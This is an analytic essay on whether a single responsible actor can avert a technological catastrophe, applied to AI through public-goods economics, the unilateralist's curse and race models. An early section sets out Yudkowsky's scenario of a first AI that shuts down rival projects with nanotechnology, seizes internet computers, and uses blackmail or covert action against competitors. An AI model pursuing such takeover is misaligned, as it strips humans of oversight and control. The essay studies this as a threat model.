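# Is one responsible actor enough to prevent a technological catastrophe?

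## The argument and its premises

The one-actor argument is the claim that a single competent and ethical decision-maker is enough to prevent a technological catastrophe. That decision-maker might be a company that builds a dangerous technology safely before anyone else builds it badly, a state that gives up a weapon, an officer who refuses an order, or an investor who chooses which project to fund. On this view, humanity can survive a good deal of recklessness if one responsible actor is in a position to prevent the catastrophe. Critics reply that one careless actor is enough to cause the disaster, so the good conduct of any other single actor would not prevent it.

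The argument has no standard text under this name, and writers usually make it in passing. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on competition in AI, the second-best outcome is "for the good guys to win a race". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends raising the chance that the politicians and chief executives with the most power over superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) are "responsible, competent, and accountable". Both remarks assume that the character of a few people at the top could matter a great deal, but neither amounts to a claim that one responsible person would be enough.

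Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, define their subject as a risk that could "wreak death and destruction on a global scale", and "catastrophe" is used here in that sense. It covers everything from a war or plague that kills a large part of humanity to extinction. The range matters because survivors can still learn from any disaster short of extinction. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models of their day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The front-runner's lead is the time its closest competitor would need to match its best system.

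### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

The clearest early statement of the argument is in section 10 of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2008) sorts proposals for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everyone to cooperate, so a lone defector or a small group can make it fail. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing body, such as a legislature, an electorate or the states of the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to accomplish a particular task.

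Yudkowsky considers unanimous strategies unworkable, though people keep proposing them. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed after decades of work, but he warns that they seem more effective than they are because history books focus on the movements that made progress. He considers local strategies ordinarily the most plausible, since raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

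Yudkowsky argues that the technology determines whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe, and that people can no more choose this than they can choose the speed of light. He considers several possibilities for AI, which differ in how much harm one bad system can do and how much protection a good one can give. He uses "Friendly AI" to mean a system whose goals stay beneficial to humans even as it rewrites itself.

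| What an unFriendly AI can do | What Friendly AI can do | Strategy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | Many Friendly AIs can protect against a few unFriendly ones | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself | One Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can fend off any number of unFriendly ones | Local, and easy |
| The first AI past a key threshold can wipe out humanity | The first AI past that threshold can stop hostile AIs from arising or doing harm | Local, and difficult |
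| One AI can wipe out humanity despite the efforts of Friendly AIs | No AI can stop researchers from building one AI after another | Unanimous, and impossible |

Yudkowsky bet on the difficult local case. He based this bet on what he calls a first-mover effect, meaning that the fate of intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first crosses some key threshold.

Yudkowsky offers more than one candidate for the threshold. One is the point at which self-improvement sustains itself, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement produces about 1,667 in all and the process dies out. At 1.0006, the expected total has no limit. Another candidate is fast control over the physical world. He imagines one AI that solves protein folding three days before its rival and invents nanotechnology six hours before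 it. That six-hour lead is enough for the first AI to use the technology to shut down the rival's research. Alternatively, the first AI to take over the internet's computers might deny them to all others, then suppress competing projects by economic dominance, blackmail or covert action. As a precedent, he cites *Homo sapiens*, which was only slightly ahead of its chimpanzee cousins but ended up with all the technology.

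If there is such an effect, humanity has to get Friendly AI right only "in one place and one time". This is the one-actor argument in brief, but Yudkowsky adds that someone must succeed on the first try, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard. That actor therefore has to do nearly flawless work on an unsolved problem while competing with others.

The argument seems to depend on AI improving very fast. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the volume in which Yudkowsky's chapter appeared, found some of his claims about speed implausible but thought that they hardly mattered, because the argument requires only that being first confers an important advantage. But an important advantage is less than the power to stop every later project, and a slow rise gives rivals time to catch up or resist. Yudkowsky himself allowed that if no sharp jump in intelligence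 came, the strategy should change to making a majority of AIs Friendly, in which case one actor would no longer be enough.

Yudkowsky also argues that an actor who merely abstains can do much less to prevent a catastrophe. In his scheme, speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, but slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian task, and halting it tends to require unanimity, which is impossible. A developer who builds an AI that chooses not to grow beyond a fixed level has the same problem. Unless that AI can defeat unrestrained ones or prevent their creation, it does not change the outcome, because others will keep building AIs until one is unrestrained. Protective technology may also come too late or not at all. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and no shield yet stops a nuclear explosion.

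### The mirror reply

For some years, MIRI intended to be the one responsible actor. In a video first hosted in 2011, Yudkowsky explained the organisation's founding logic: "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." The researcher Wei Dai, who had opposed the plan since 2004, reopened the dispute in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). In the discussion that followed, Steven Byrnes defended the plan as the least bad available. He argued that if somebody will eventually build superintelligence regardless, listing the dangers of MIRI building it proves little without comparing them to the dangers of somebody else building it.

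Dai answered that a small team aiming for speed and secrecy isn't competent to verify its own work, however many times it checks. Cryptographers have published protocols with security proofs that a whole research community could review and had every incentive to find flaws in, yet the protocols turned out years later to be insecure because of some assumption in the proof. Dai thinks it lucky that MIRI's ideas fell well short of working, since otherwise MIRI itself might well have destroyed the world. This objection is sharper than the usual complaint about careless rivals, because the responsible actor could itself be careless without knowing it.

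Yudkowsky has since reversed his position, arguing in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that stopping any single company, manager or scientist would not change the course of AI. According to Yudkowsky, if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, he would be "fired and replaced". If Google's founders closed its AI research, the researchers would leave for other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier, would still sell all the chips it made, because other AI companies would buy the ruined company's share. Each coal plant not built leaves a little less carbon in the air, but he argues that partial successes against AI do not add up in this way. Shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5% of people.

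He proposes a worldwide ban, with the specialised chips for large AI systems gathered into a limited number of datacentres under international supervision. This looks like the unanimous strategy that he had called impossible in 2008, except that the great powers would enforce the ban on countries that rejected it, using conventional weapons as a last resort. Every country would therefore have to comply, whether or not it had agreed to the ban.

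Yudkowsky accepts that some developers are more responsible than others. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that he told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's management is noticeably worse than the pack and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but that "none of this makes a difference." He gives his reasoning in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists the book's three explicit premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are clearly doomed. A review in Lawfare judged the book's central thesis unproven.

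Yudkowsky's views in 2008 and 2026 differ less than they seem to. In both years he held that one unFriendly superintelligence could kill everyone. By 2026 he had given up the hope that some actor could build a Friendly one in time, which left only the threatening half of the first-mover assumption. Somebody who still has that hope can accept everything he says about the careless actor and reject his conclusion. One careless developer may be enough to destroy humanity and one responsible developer enough to save it, in which case the outcome depends on which of them builds superintelligence first.

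### Four premises

So the mirror reply does not settle the matter by itself. To see what would, it helps to write the argument out:

1. One actor's action would be sufficient to avert the catastrophe.
2. At least one competent and ethical actor exists among those with the power to take that action.
3. That actor can act in time.
4. That actor will act, and nobody will replace the actor or push the actor out.

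The conclusion follows from the four premises together, and the argument fails if any of them is false. A defender must show that all four hold for the same actor and the same technology. It is not enough if some hold only for a brilliant safety researcher without a laboratory and the rest only for a powerful executive without scruples.

Premise 1 is mostly a claim about the technology. Economists distinguish best-shot goods, whose level depends on the largest single contribution, from weakest-link goods, whose level depends on the smallest, and the one-actor argument treats safety as a best-shot good. The word "sufficient" is also ambiguous. An officer who refuses to fire a missile may be enough to prevent a war that day, but if the missiles stay in place, the next crisis will need another such officer. A builder in Yudkowsky's difficult local case would be enough in a much stronger sense,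 since the protection would hold against every later attempt by anyone.

Premise 2 depends on actors' competence as much as on their ethics. Yudkowsky starts his chapter by observing that hardly anyone would destroy the world on purpose, so the danger to fear is someone who presses a button sincerely believing that it does something else. Having many well-intentioned actors can even increase the risk. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, studies situations in which any one of several agents can carry out a policy on behalf of all. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the curse. If each agent judges the policy separately and acts when it looks good, the most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include someone whose optimism is mistaken.

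Another doubt concerns who ends up with power. Yudkowsky argues that the founders of AI companies and their investors have been selected for blindness to difficulties. He gives the example of Elon Musk, who he says would not be running an AI company if others could talk him out of groundless optimism. Yudkowsky offers no data for this claim, but if he is right, having more developers does little to raise the odds that one of them is responsible.

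Premise 3 introduces the lead, and it is easy to confuse the time needed after the decisive invention with the time needed before it. In the nanotechnology story, six hours after the invention are enough. But a careful developer also needs time beforehand for safety work that a careless rival skips, and this work could take months or years. A developer with a six-hour lead and a year of safety work left has to choose between being careful and being first, a choice that formal race models quantify.

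The Hassabis example shows how an actor can satisfy the other three premises and still fail premise 4. The owners want the work to continue, so they appoint somebody who will continue it. Rivals may do worse. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* points out that a project about to gain control over everyone's future threatens every established interest and gives other powers a motive to strike first. That motive grows stronger as a lone builder gets closer to being sufficient. Premises 1 and 4 are therefore in tension, at least when outsiders can see the builder's progress.

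### Four roles

The premises apply differently to different kinds of actor. A *builder* makes a safeguard, or a safe version of the technology, that protects everyone, as MIRI hoped to do with Friendly AI. Builders depend most on their lead.

A *blocker* stops a dangerous act by refusing something the act requires, such as consent or a vital supply. By the usual account, the Soviet naval officer Vasili Arkhipov was a blocker in October 1962, when he withheld the agreement a submarine captain needed to fire a nuclear torpedo. A blocker does not need a lead but must be indispensable, and most people who work on AI are not. If chips are the limiting resource, as Yudkowsky maintains, a blocker in AI is more likely to be found among those who make or control them than among executives or researchers.

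An *example-setter* holds back in the hope that others will follow. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, before any treaty banned them. In AI, the closest recent case may be Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to delay the general release of its model Mythos and give it only to selected corporations. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* attributes the decision to worry about the model's hacking abilities. One 2026 proposal, that a company shut down altogether, would go much further. Strictly speaking, an example-setter never satisfies premise 1 alone, because the example doesn't avert a catastrophe until others copy it.

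The *funder* is an investor or donor who uses money or votes to make one of the other three effective. Brian Atkins, an entrepreneur who had sold the web company Hypermart, became the founding funder of MIRI, a would-be builder. Funders face all the uncertainties of the people they back, as well as uncertainty about whom to back. According to a history quoted in the discussion of Dai's post, Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel. DeepMind later became a frontier developer, and MIRI never built its Friendly AI.

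## How individual actions add up to safety or danger

Whether one actor can avert a catastrophe depends on how the actions of many actors combine. Economists treat safety from a global catastrophe as a public good, meaning that nobody can exclude anyone else from it and one person's benefit doesn't reduce what is left for others. They used to assume that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer analysed two other rules, weakest link and best shot.

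Suppose n actors contribute x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and everyone then enjoys the amount X. The table applies each rule to five actors who contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units, and then to the same five after the middle one raises its contribution from 3 to 10.

| Rule | What everyone enjoys | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 15 | 22 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 1 | 1 |
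| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 5 | 10 |

A dike around an island is a weakest-link good, since the sea comes in over the lowest stretch however high the others are. The search for a vaccine is close to a best-shot good, because once one laboratory has a good vaccine, the failures of the others matter little. The middle actor's extra effort doubled everyone's protection under the best-shot rule but added none under the weakest-link rule.

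The rule also changes how much people want to contribute. Hirshleifer showed that free riding, which means sharing a benefit while leaving the effort to others, does less damage under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, an islander who skimps on one stretch of dike floods his own house, and no neighbour can make up the difference by building higher elsewhere. Hirshleifer thought this explained the unselfishness people often show in disasters, when a community may survive only if each member does his duty. Under the best-shot rule, a laboratory that gives up the search for a vaccine still gets the vaccine if another laboratory succeeds. Every actor therefore has the most reason to wait for somebody else in the situations where one actor could be enough.

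*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources commentary from the time of the 2007 Bali climate talks, sorts global threats along these lines. If astronomers found a massive asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years, one successful mission would save everyone, and a single country would have reason enough to pay for it. Smallpox eradication needed every country. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the disease would still exist if nobody had isolated the patient and vaccinated the patient's contacts. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and according to the commentary, eradication would probably fail today. Greenhouse gases follow the summation rule. The two largest emitters, the United States and China, each accounted for no more than a quarter of the problem, so neither could solve it alone.

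In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett gives a condition under which one country may supply a global good alone. The condition applies to a good that either exists or doesn't, and that costs C to supply. B₁ is the benefit to the country that gains most from the good, B₂ is the benefit to the country that gains second most, and so on through all N countries. If B₁ > C, somebody will probably supply the good, and the country that gains most may well pay the full cost. The polio vaccine met this condition, with the United States as the country that gained most. If C is larger than B₁ but smaller than B₁ + B₂ + … + B_N, no country gains by paying alone, but together they would gain by sharing the cost. European countries shared the cost of the particle physics laboratory CERN for this reason. Vaccines against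 tropical diseases have lagged because the rich countries that could afford the research do not suffer from the diseases.

When Barrett's condition holds (B₁ > C), a selfish actor has reason to carry out the rescue if it has the means to pay. Ethics matters when C exceeds B₁ but not the total benefit. A selfish actor would then decline, while one that gives others' benefits as much weight as its own would accept the loss. Even when B₁ exceeds C, a rescue may not come promptly. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* notes that best-shot goods such as an asteroid defence tend to be undersupplied without coordination, because leaders would rather impose the costs on other countries that could pay.

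### One technology, both rules

These rules describe actions rather than whole technologies, and a single technology can involve actions that follow different rules. *Cooperate or perish*, an essay by Ben Harack for Vision of Earth, warns that AI, nanotechnology and biotechnology may each lead to weakest-link risks, since one country's research on biological weapons could endanger everyone. Refraining from engineering a virus is a weakest-link task because every capable laboratory has to refrain, but inventing a vaccine against that virus is a best-shot task. In AI, one team could discover how to build a superintelligence that reliably does what people want, but every team has to refrain from building one that doesn't. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* covers "mutual restraint" in its own chapter, separate from single best efforts and weakest links.

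Discovering a safeguard may not be enough, because a method for training safe AI doesn't protect anyone from a developer who ignores it. One actor can solve the best-shot problem of inventing the method and still leave the weakest-link problem of getting every developer to adopt it. An English doctor introduced the smallpox vaccine in 1796, but eradicating the disease took a campaign across every affected country in the twentieth century. A builder avoids the adoption problem only if the safeguard also works against people who refuse to use it, as Yudkowsky assumes in his difficult local case.

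The number of people a dangerous act requires can matter far more than how good those people are. If the act needs everybody's agreement, one refusal is enough to prevent it, as Arkhipov's was on the submarine B-59. But if anybody can carry out the act alone, preventing it requires everybody to refuse.

### What one responsible actor is worth

Some invented numbers show how large the difference is. They are illustrations, and nobody has measured the corresponding quantities for real companies or states.

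Suppose that five people each have a 30% chance of being responsible, independently of one another. If a missile launch needs all five to agree, one responsible person is enough to prevent it, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If any one of them can launch the missile alone, all five must be responsible to prevent a launch, and the chance of that is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%.

The 83% figure assumes that each actor behaves independently. Companies in one industry face the same investors, customers and governments, which can make them careful or careless together. Suppose that half the time a shared pressure makes everyone irresponsible, and that otherwise each actor is responsible with probability 0.6. Each actor still has a 30% chance of being responsible overall.

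| | At least one of five is responsible | All five are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actors | 83% | 0.24% |
| Actors under a shared pressure | 49% | 3.9% |

Shared pressure makes it less likely that at least one actor will be responsible, but more likely that all of them will be. Ten independent actors would include at least one responsible actor 97% of the time, but under the shared pressure the chance never rises above 50%, however many actors there are. If one responsible actor is enough, adding one developer with different owners, or under a different government, therefore helps more than adding several of the same kind.

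If each of five actors has a 2% chance of causing a global disaster in any year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If one of them becomes perfectly safe, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%. Over ten years, the same change lowers the risk from 64% to 55%. That reduction may be very valuable, but most of the risk remains. If an equally risky new competitor takes the reformed actor's place, the risk returns to its original level.

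Equal risks are a special case, and perhaps an unlikely one. If one reckless actor has an 8% yearly chance of causing the disaster and four careful ones have 0.5% each, the combined chance is 9.8%. Eliminating the risk from one careful actor lowers it only to 9.4%, while eliminating the risk from the reckless one lowers it to 2%. Under a weakest-link rule, one person's conscience can matter enormously if that person runs the most dangerous project. People who already take the risk seriously can reduce the total only slightly by improving their own conduct.

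A builder can do better by creating a safeguard that ends the danger for good. Suppose the safeguard arrives at an average rate of 0.2 a year, an expected wait of five years, and the four other actors together cause disasters at a rate of 0.08 a year. If both rates stay constant, the safeguard comes first with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.08), or 71%. Doubling the builder's speed or halving the others' disaster rate raises this to 83%. This is the best case for one responsible actor, who raises the chance of lasting safety from zero to 71% without persuading anyone.

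However, if the builder's own research doubles the rate of disaster, say because rivals copy it, the chance falls from 71% to 56%. Even a safeguard that halved the danger would leave a rate of 0.04 a year, and an 86% chance of disaster over the next fifty years.

### Waiting for somebody else

These calculations treat an actor's willingness to help as fixed, but it can depend on who else might help. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) describes a commuter who sees debris on a busy road and wonders whether to phone the authorities. The effort is wasted if another driver calls, but the debris stays if every driver expects someone else to call.

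*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game. Each of n actors gains a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts loses a smaller amount, c. The actors choose at the same time. Acting is better if nobody else acts and worse otherwise, so neither choice is always best.

The game has n equilibria in which one particular actor does the job and the rest hold back. (In an equilibrium, no actor can gain by changing its own choice alone.) As Diekmann (1993) notes, actors usually can't reach any of these without coordination, because nothing tells them whose turn it is. There is also one symmetric equilibrium, in which every actor holds back with the same probability q. An actor will randomise like this only if both choices are equally good:

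- Acting gives b − c for certain.
- Holding back gives b unless all n − 1 others also hold back, so it is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average.

Setting the two equal gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so that q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody acts is qⁿ, which is (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose the cost of helping is a tenth of the benefit. A lone actor always helps, because the benefit exceeds the cost and there is nobody to wait for. With two actors, each helps 90% of the time, and the chance of no rescue is 1%. With five, each helps 44% of the time, and the chance of no rescue is 5.6%. That chance is 7.7% with ten actors and approaches 10% as the group grows. Adding potential rescuers makes rescue less likely because each newcomer gives the others more reason to hold back.

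This partly supports the one-actor argument. An actor who knows that nobody else can help has the strongest motive to act, and the failure rate stays below c/b however large the group. If each of the five counts the others' benefits as fully as its own, the effective c/b falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and the chance that nobody acts falls from 5.6% to about 0.75%. It doesn't fall to zero, because the five still don't know which of them should act. Naming one of them in advance would eliminate the remaining risk, as long as that person kept to the agreement.

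Bergstrom and colleagues estimate from an experiment that between 15% and 36% of subjects are "let-me-do-it" types, who want to be the one who helps. The share depends on the cost of helping and on whether helpers get recognition. They argue that such people can overcome the free-rider problem, and Diekmann's formula supports this for large groups. If 15% of people always help, the chance that a group of thirty contains no such person is under 1%. In a small group, the others can cancel the benefit by helping less often. With five actors and a cost ratio of 0.1, each actor already helps 44% of the time in equilibrium. If everybody knows that 15%, or even 36%, of people always help, the rest help less often, and the chance that nobody helps stays at 5.6%. The small-group case is the relevant one for frontier AI, which has a handful of leading companies.

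Diekmann's game also assumes that helping works. Commenters on *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, a forum post about existential risks, disagreed about the incentive to act when success is uncertain. One argued that somebody who makes a disproportionate effort to prevent human extinction still gains massively if the effort succeeds, unlike a careful herder whose neighbours overgraze the common pasture. The reply was that the small probability of success makes the expected personal return negative. In Diekmann's terms, suppose the benefit b is again ten times the cost c, but acting averts the disaster only one time in twenty. The expected benefit is then half the cost, and a self-interested actor will not act even when alone. An actor who cares about billions of other people might, so prevention again depends on ethics.

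### When the rescuer is wrong

All of this assumes that the rescuer knows what would help. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) drop that assumption in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, N agents care only about the common good, and any one of them can launch an initiative alone. The initiative has a true value V\*, which may be negative. Each agent estimates V\* with its own random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

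If F(z) is the probability that an agent's error is smaller than z, then a given agent mistakes a harmful initiative with true value V\* for a good one with probability 1 − F(−V\*). The probability that at least one of the N agents makes this mistake and acts on it is 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

If an initiative's true value is −1 and agents' errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 29% with two agents, about 50% with four and 58% with five. If the initiative is instead worth +1, the chance that all five overlook it is only about one in ten thousand. A best-shot rescue is reliable because any one of several people can provide it, but this also makes a mistaken rescue likely. The formula has the same form as the one behind the 83% above, and gives the chance that at least one person volunteers,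 whether or not that person ought to act.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his disclosure did more harm than good, but he was not careless. The case of Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, is easier to judge. Many others could have imported rabbits, but one man who thought they would do little harm was enough.

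One proposed remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which anyone who could act alone should become reluctant enough to offset the group's bias towards action. One way to do this is to estimate the initiative's value assuming that everyone else has judged it harmful, because one's own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In a version of the model where good and bad initiatives are equally common, two agents should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only if it exceeds 1, which is one standard deviation above zero. Agents who can communicate may pool their information or take a majority vote. Letting one member decide, even one chosen for an irrelevant trait such as height, would also remove the bias, because only one judgement would count.

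Under this advice, a developer who alone among five believes that its superintelligence is safe to switch on should treat the other four opinions as evidence that it is wrong. Dai made a similar complaint about MIRI's small and secretive team. However, the strength of this evidence depends on how well the others judge. If four rivals oppose a safety measure because it would cost them money, their opposition is weak evidence against it. Bostrom and colleagues consider wider electorates, including everyone the initiative would affect, and the same reasoning could support excluding people with a stake in the wrong answer.

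The curse works in reverse when any member of a group can veto an initiative, because the most pessimistic judgement decides and too few good initiatives go ahead. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) therefore advises potential blockers to raise their estimate of the benefits. But wrongly blocking an initiative can do far less harm than wrongly going ahead, so a responsible blocker can accept being wrong more often than a responsible builder can. For example, an officer who wrongly refuses to fire a nuclear torpedo loses a submarine at worst, whereas one who wrongly agrees may start a nuclear war.

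Some people doubt that unilateral action needs discouraging. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, complains that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a strong counterexample. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who were right and forget those who were wrong. They also allow that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by counteracting that deference.

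Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often solve the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to find the side effects. An entrepreneur with an unpopular idea usually loses only the investors' money. He thinks the curse matters most where no later check will catch the error, which he expects with rare but extreme disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three categories.

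### The free driver

One actor can go too far even when everyone agrees on the facts. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, contrasts cutting emissions, which is expensive and invites free riding, with spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to block sunlight. Spraying is so cheap that a single state that felt endangered could do it alone. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem because that state would be deciding for the whole planet.

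Suppose that five states want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. If each can spray as much as it likes and none can undo the spraying, the world gets 1.5 degrees. The largest contribution determines the outcome, as with a best-shot good, but more cooling is not always better, so the largest contribution can be the most harmful. Unlike the agents in the unilateralist's curse, the states might agree on every fact and still want different amounts, because a hot country may gain from cooling that ruins the harvest in a cold one.

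Weitzman proposes a supermajority vote as the remedy, and proves that in his model this rule reaches the best outcome for the states as a whole. In the example, if each further step of cooling needed four votes out of five, the states would stop at 0.2 degrees. Any state can now cool the planet alone, but under the rule it would need the consent of most states, so a minority could block it. Someone would still have to enforce the rule against the state that wants 1.5 degrees and can afford the aircraft.

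A lone AI builder could be a free driver too. A company that made a superintelligence to protect everyone would also decide what counted as protection and what people had to give up for it. Even if the company's engineering was flawless, its values might differ from theirs. People would also be less able to resist this superintelligence the more it protected them from other AIs.

### One AGI project or several

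AI governance researchers have debated which rule applies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who wrote it, say the answer is very unclear, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power in one project closely tied to the US government.

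A commenter on the post objected that it had left out an important argument. The commenter compared each AGI project to a draw from an urn of safe and unsafe AIs, where a single unsafe draw could be fatal. More projects therefore mean more risk, even if the companies don't race each other. The commenter also thought that attack is easier than defence, so a safe AI built three months before an unsafe one would provide little protection. On this view, it would be better to have a few closely inspected projects than many.

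One reply to the idea that one bad apple spoils the bunch is that "one good apple saves the bunch" is just as plausible. A single responsible lab could find and share a way to make advanced AI safe, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AIs to seek power, or show that careful development can be profitable. Other companies could then no longer claim that safety was impossible.

The commenter thought that these achievements, if they happened, would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, but doubted that the benefits would spread. The commenter argued that a company sharing a safety method would be giving valuable secrets to competitors, and that perhaps fewer than 500 people could check a complicated proof that one company's AI was safe. The author answered that most people already rely on experts or regulators to judge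 such things, and that customers would have a selfish reason to prefer an AI that did what they wanted.

The author also compared five projects, two of which have solved the safety problem, with one project that has a 40% chance of having solved it, and the five seemed better to the author. That is right if one solution protects everyone, because the five projects are then certain to be safe. But if one unsafe project destroys everyone, the five are certain to end in disaster, while the single project still has a 40% chance of safety. With only one project, the maximum and minimum levels of safety are the same, so merging the five into one gives up certain safety in the first case to avoid certain disaster in the second.

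Neither side considered time, which changes the answer. Suppose each project finds a universal safeguard at a rate of a per year and causes a catastrophe at a rate of h per year. With m projects, the safeguard comes first with probability ma/(ma + mh). The m cancels, leaving a/(a + h). If a is 0.04 and h is 0.016, the chance is 71% with either one project or five, although five projects reach an outcome five times sooner. More projects mean more chances of catastrophe, as the commenter said, but they also mean proportionally more chances of finding the safeguard, so the number of projects alone doesn't affect which is likely to come first.

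Adding companies changes the chance of achieving safety before a catastrophe only if it raises the rate of one more than the other. If five companies all try the same approach to safety, they may achieve it no faster than one company would, while still running five separate risks. The chance then falls from 71% to 33%. If instead competition makes each company twice as dangerous, the chance falls from 71% to 56%.

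The best number of projects also depends on what happens outside them. If universities and government institutes would find the safeguard at a rate of 0.1 a year without any company's help, one project gives a 90% chance of safety and five give 79%, because a slower industry leaves the outsiders more time. If outsiders instead contribute no safety but cause catastrophes at a rate of 0.05 a year, as a careless foreign programme might, one project gives 38% and five give 61%, because more projects are likelier to find the safeguard before outsiders cause a catastrophe. So even if two people agree about how responsible the companies are, the one who expects outside help has reason to want fewer projects than the one who fears a rival abroad.

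The author concluded that the good apple wins by a large margin at the capabilities of the time and for a few years after, but that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons that could end the world. In the formula, h is small at first and grows with capability. A responsible lab is therefore most likely to be enough early on, when its rivals' mistakes are still survivable. That is also when it has the least evidence about the systems that will need the safeguard.

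## What race models say about a careful competitor

Safety work takes time, so a company that fears losing a race has reason to do less of it. A careful competitor might make the others safer, just as a careless one can make them more dangerous. Much of the formal work on this competitive pressure builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build a transformative AI.

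Each team has a capability c (its talent, money and other resources) and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the other teams' precautions don't affect it.

The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and losing is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

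Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. If Δ is at least e, the leader can choose full safety and stay ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates this result and the average risk that follows from it. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety level is 0.375, which means a 62.5% chance of disaster.

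More teams make the race more dangerous because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

### A team that never cuts corners

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, every team can adjust its safety to the competition, but the same rules cover a team that always chooses full safety (s = 1). This choice lowers the team's score by one unit, so it beats a rival that takes no precautions only if its capability is more than one unit higher. If its advantage is smaller, the rival wins and is certain to cause a disaster.

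A calculating rival takes fewer risks, because it gives up only as much safety as it needs to win. If the careful team leads by Δ, the rival can win with a safety level just below 1 − Δ. It prefers this to losing safely, which it values at 1 − e, only when Δ is less than e. So the careful team wins if its lead exceeds e, and otherwise it loses to a rival whose chance of causing a disaster is about Δ.

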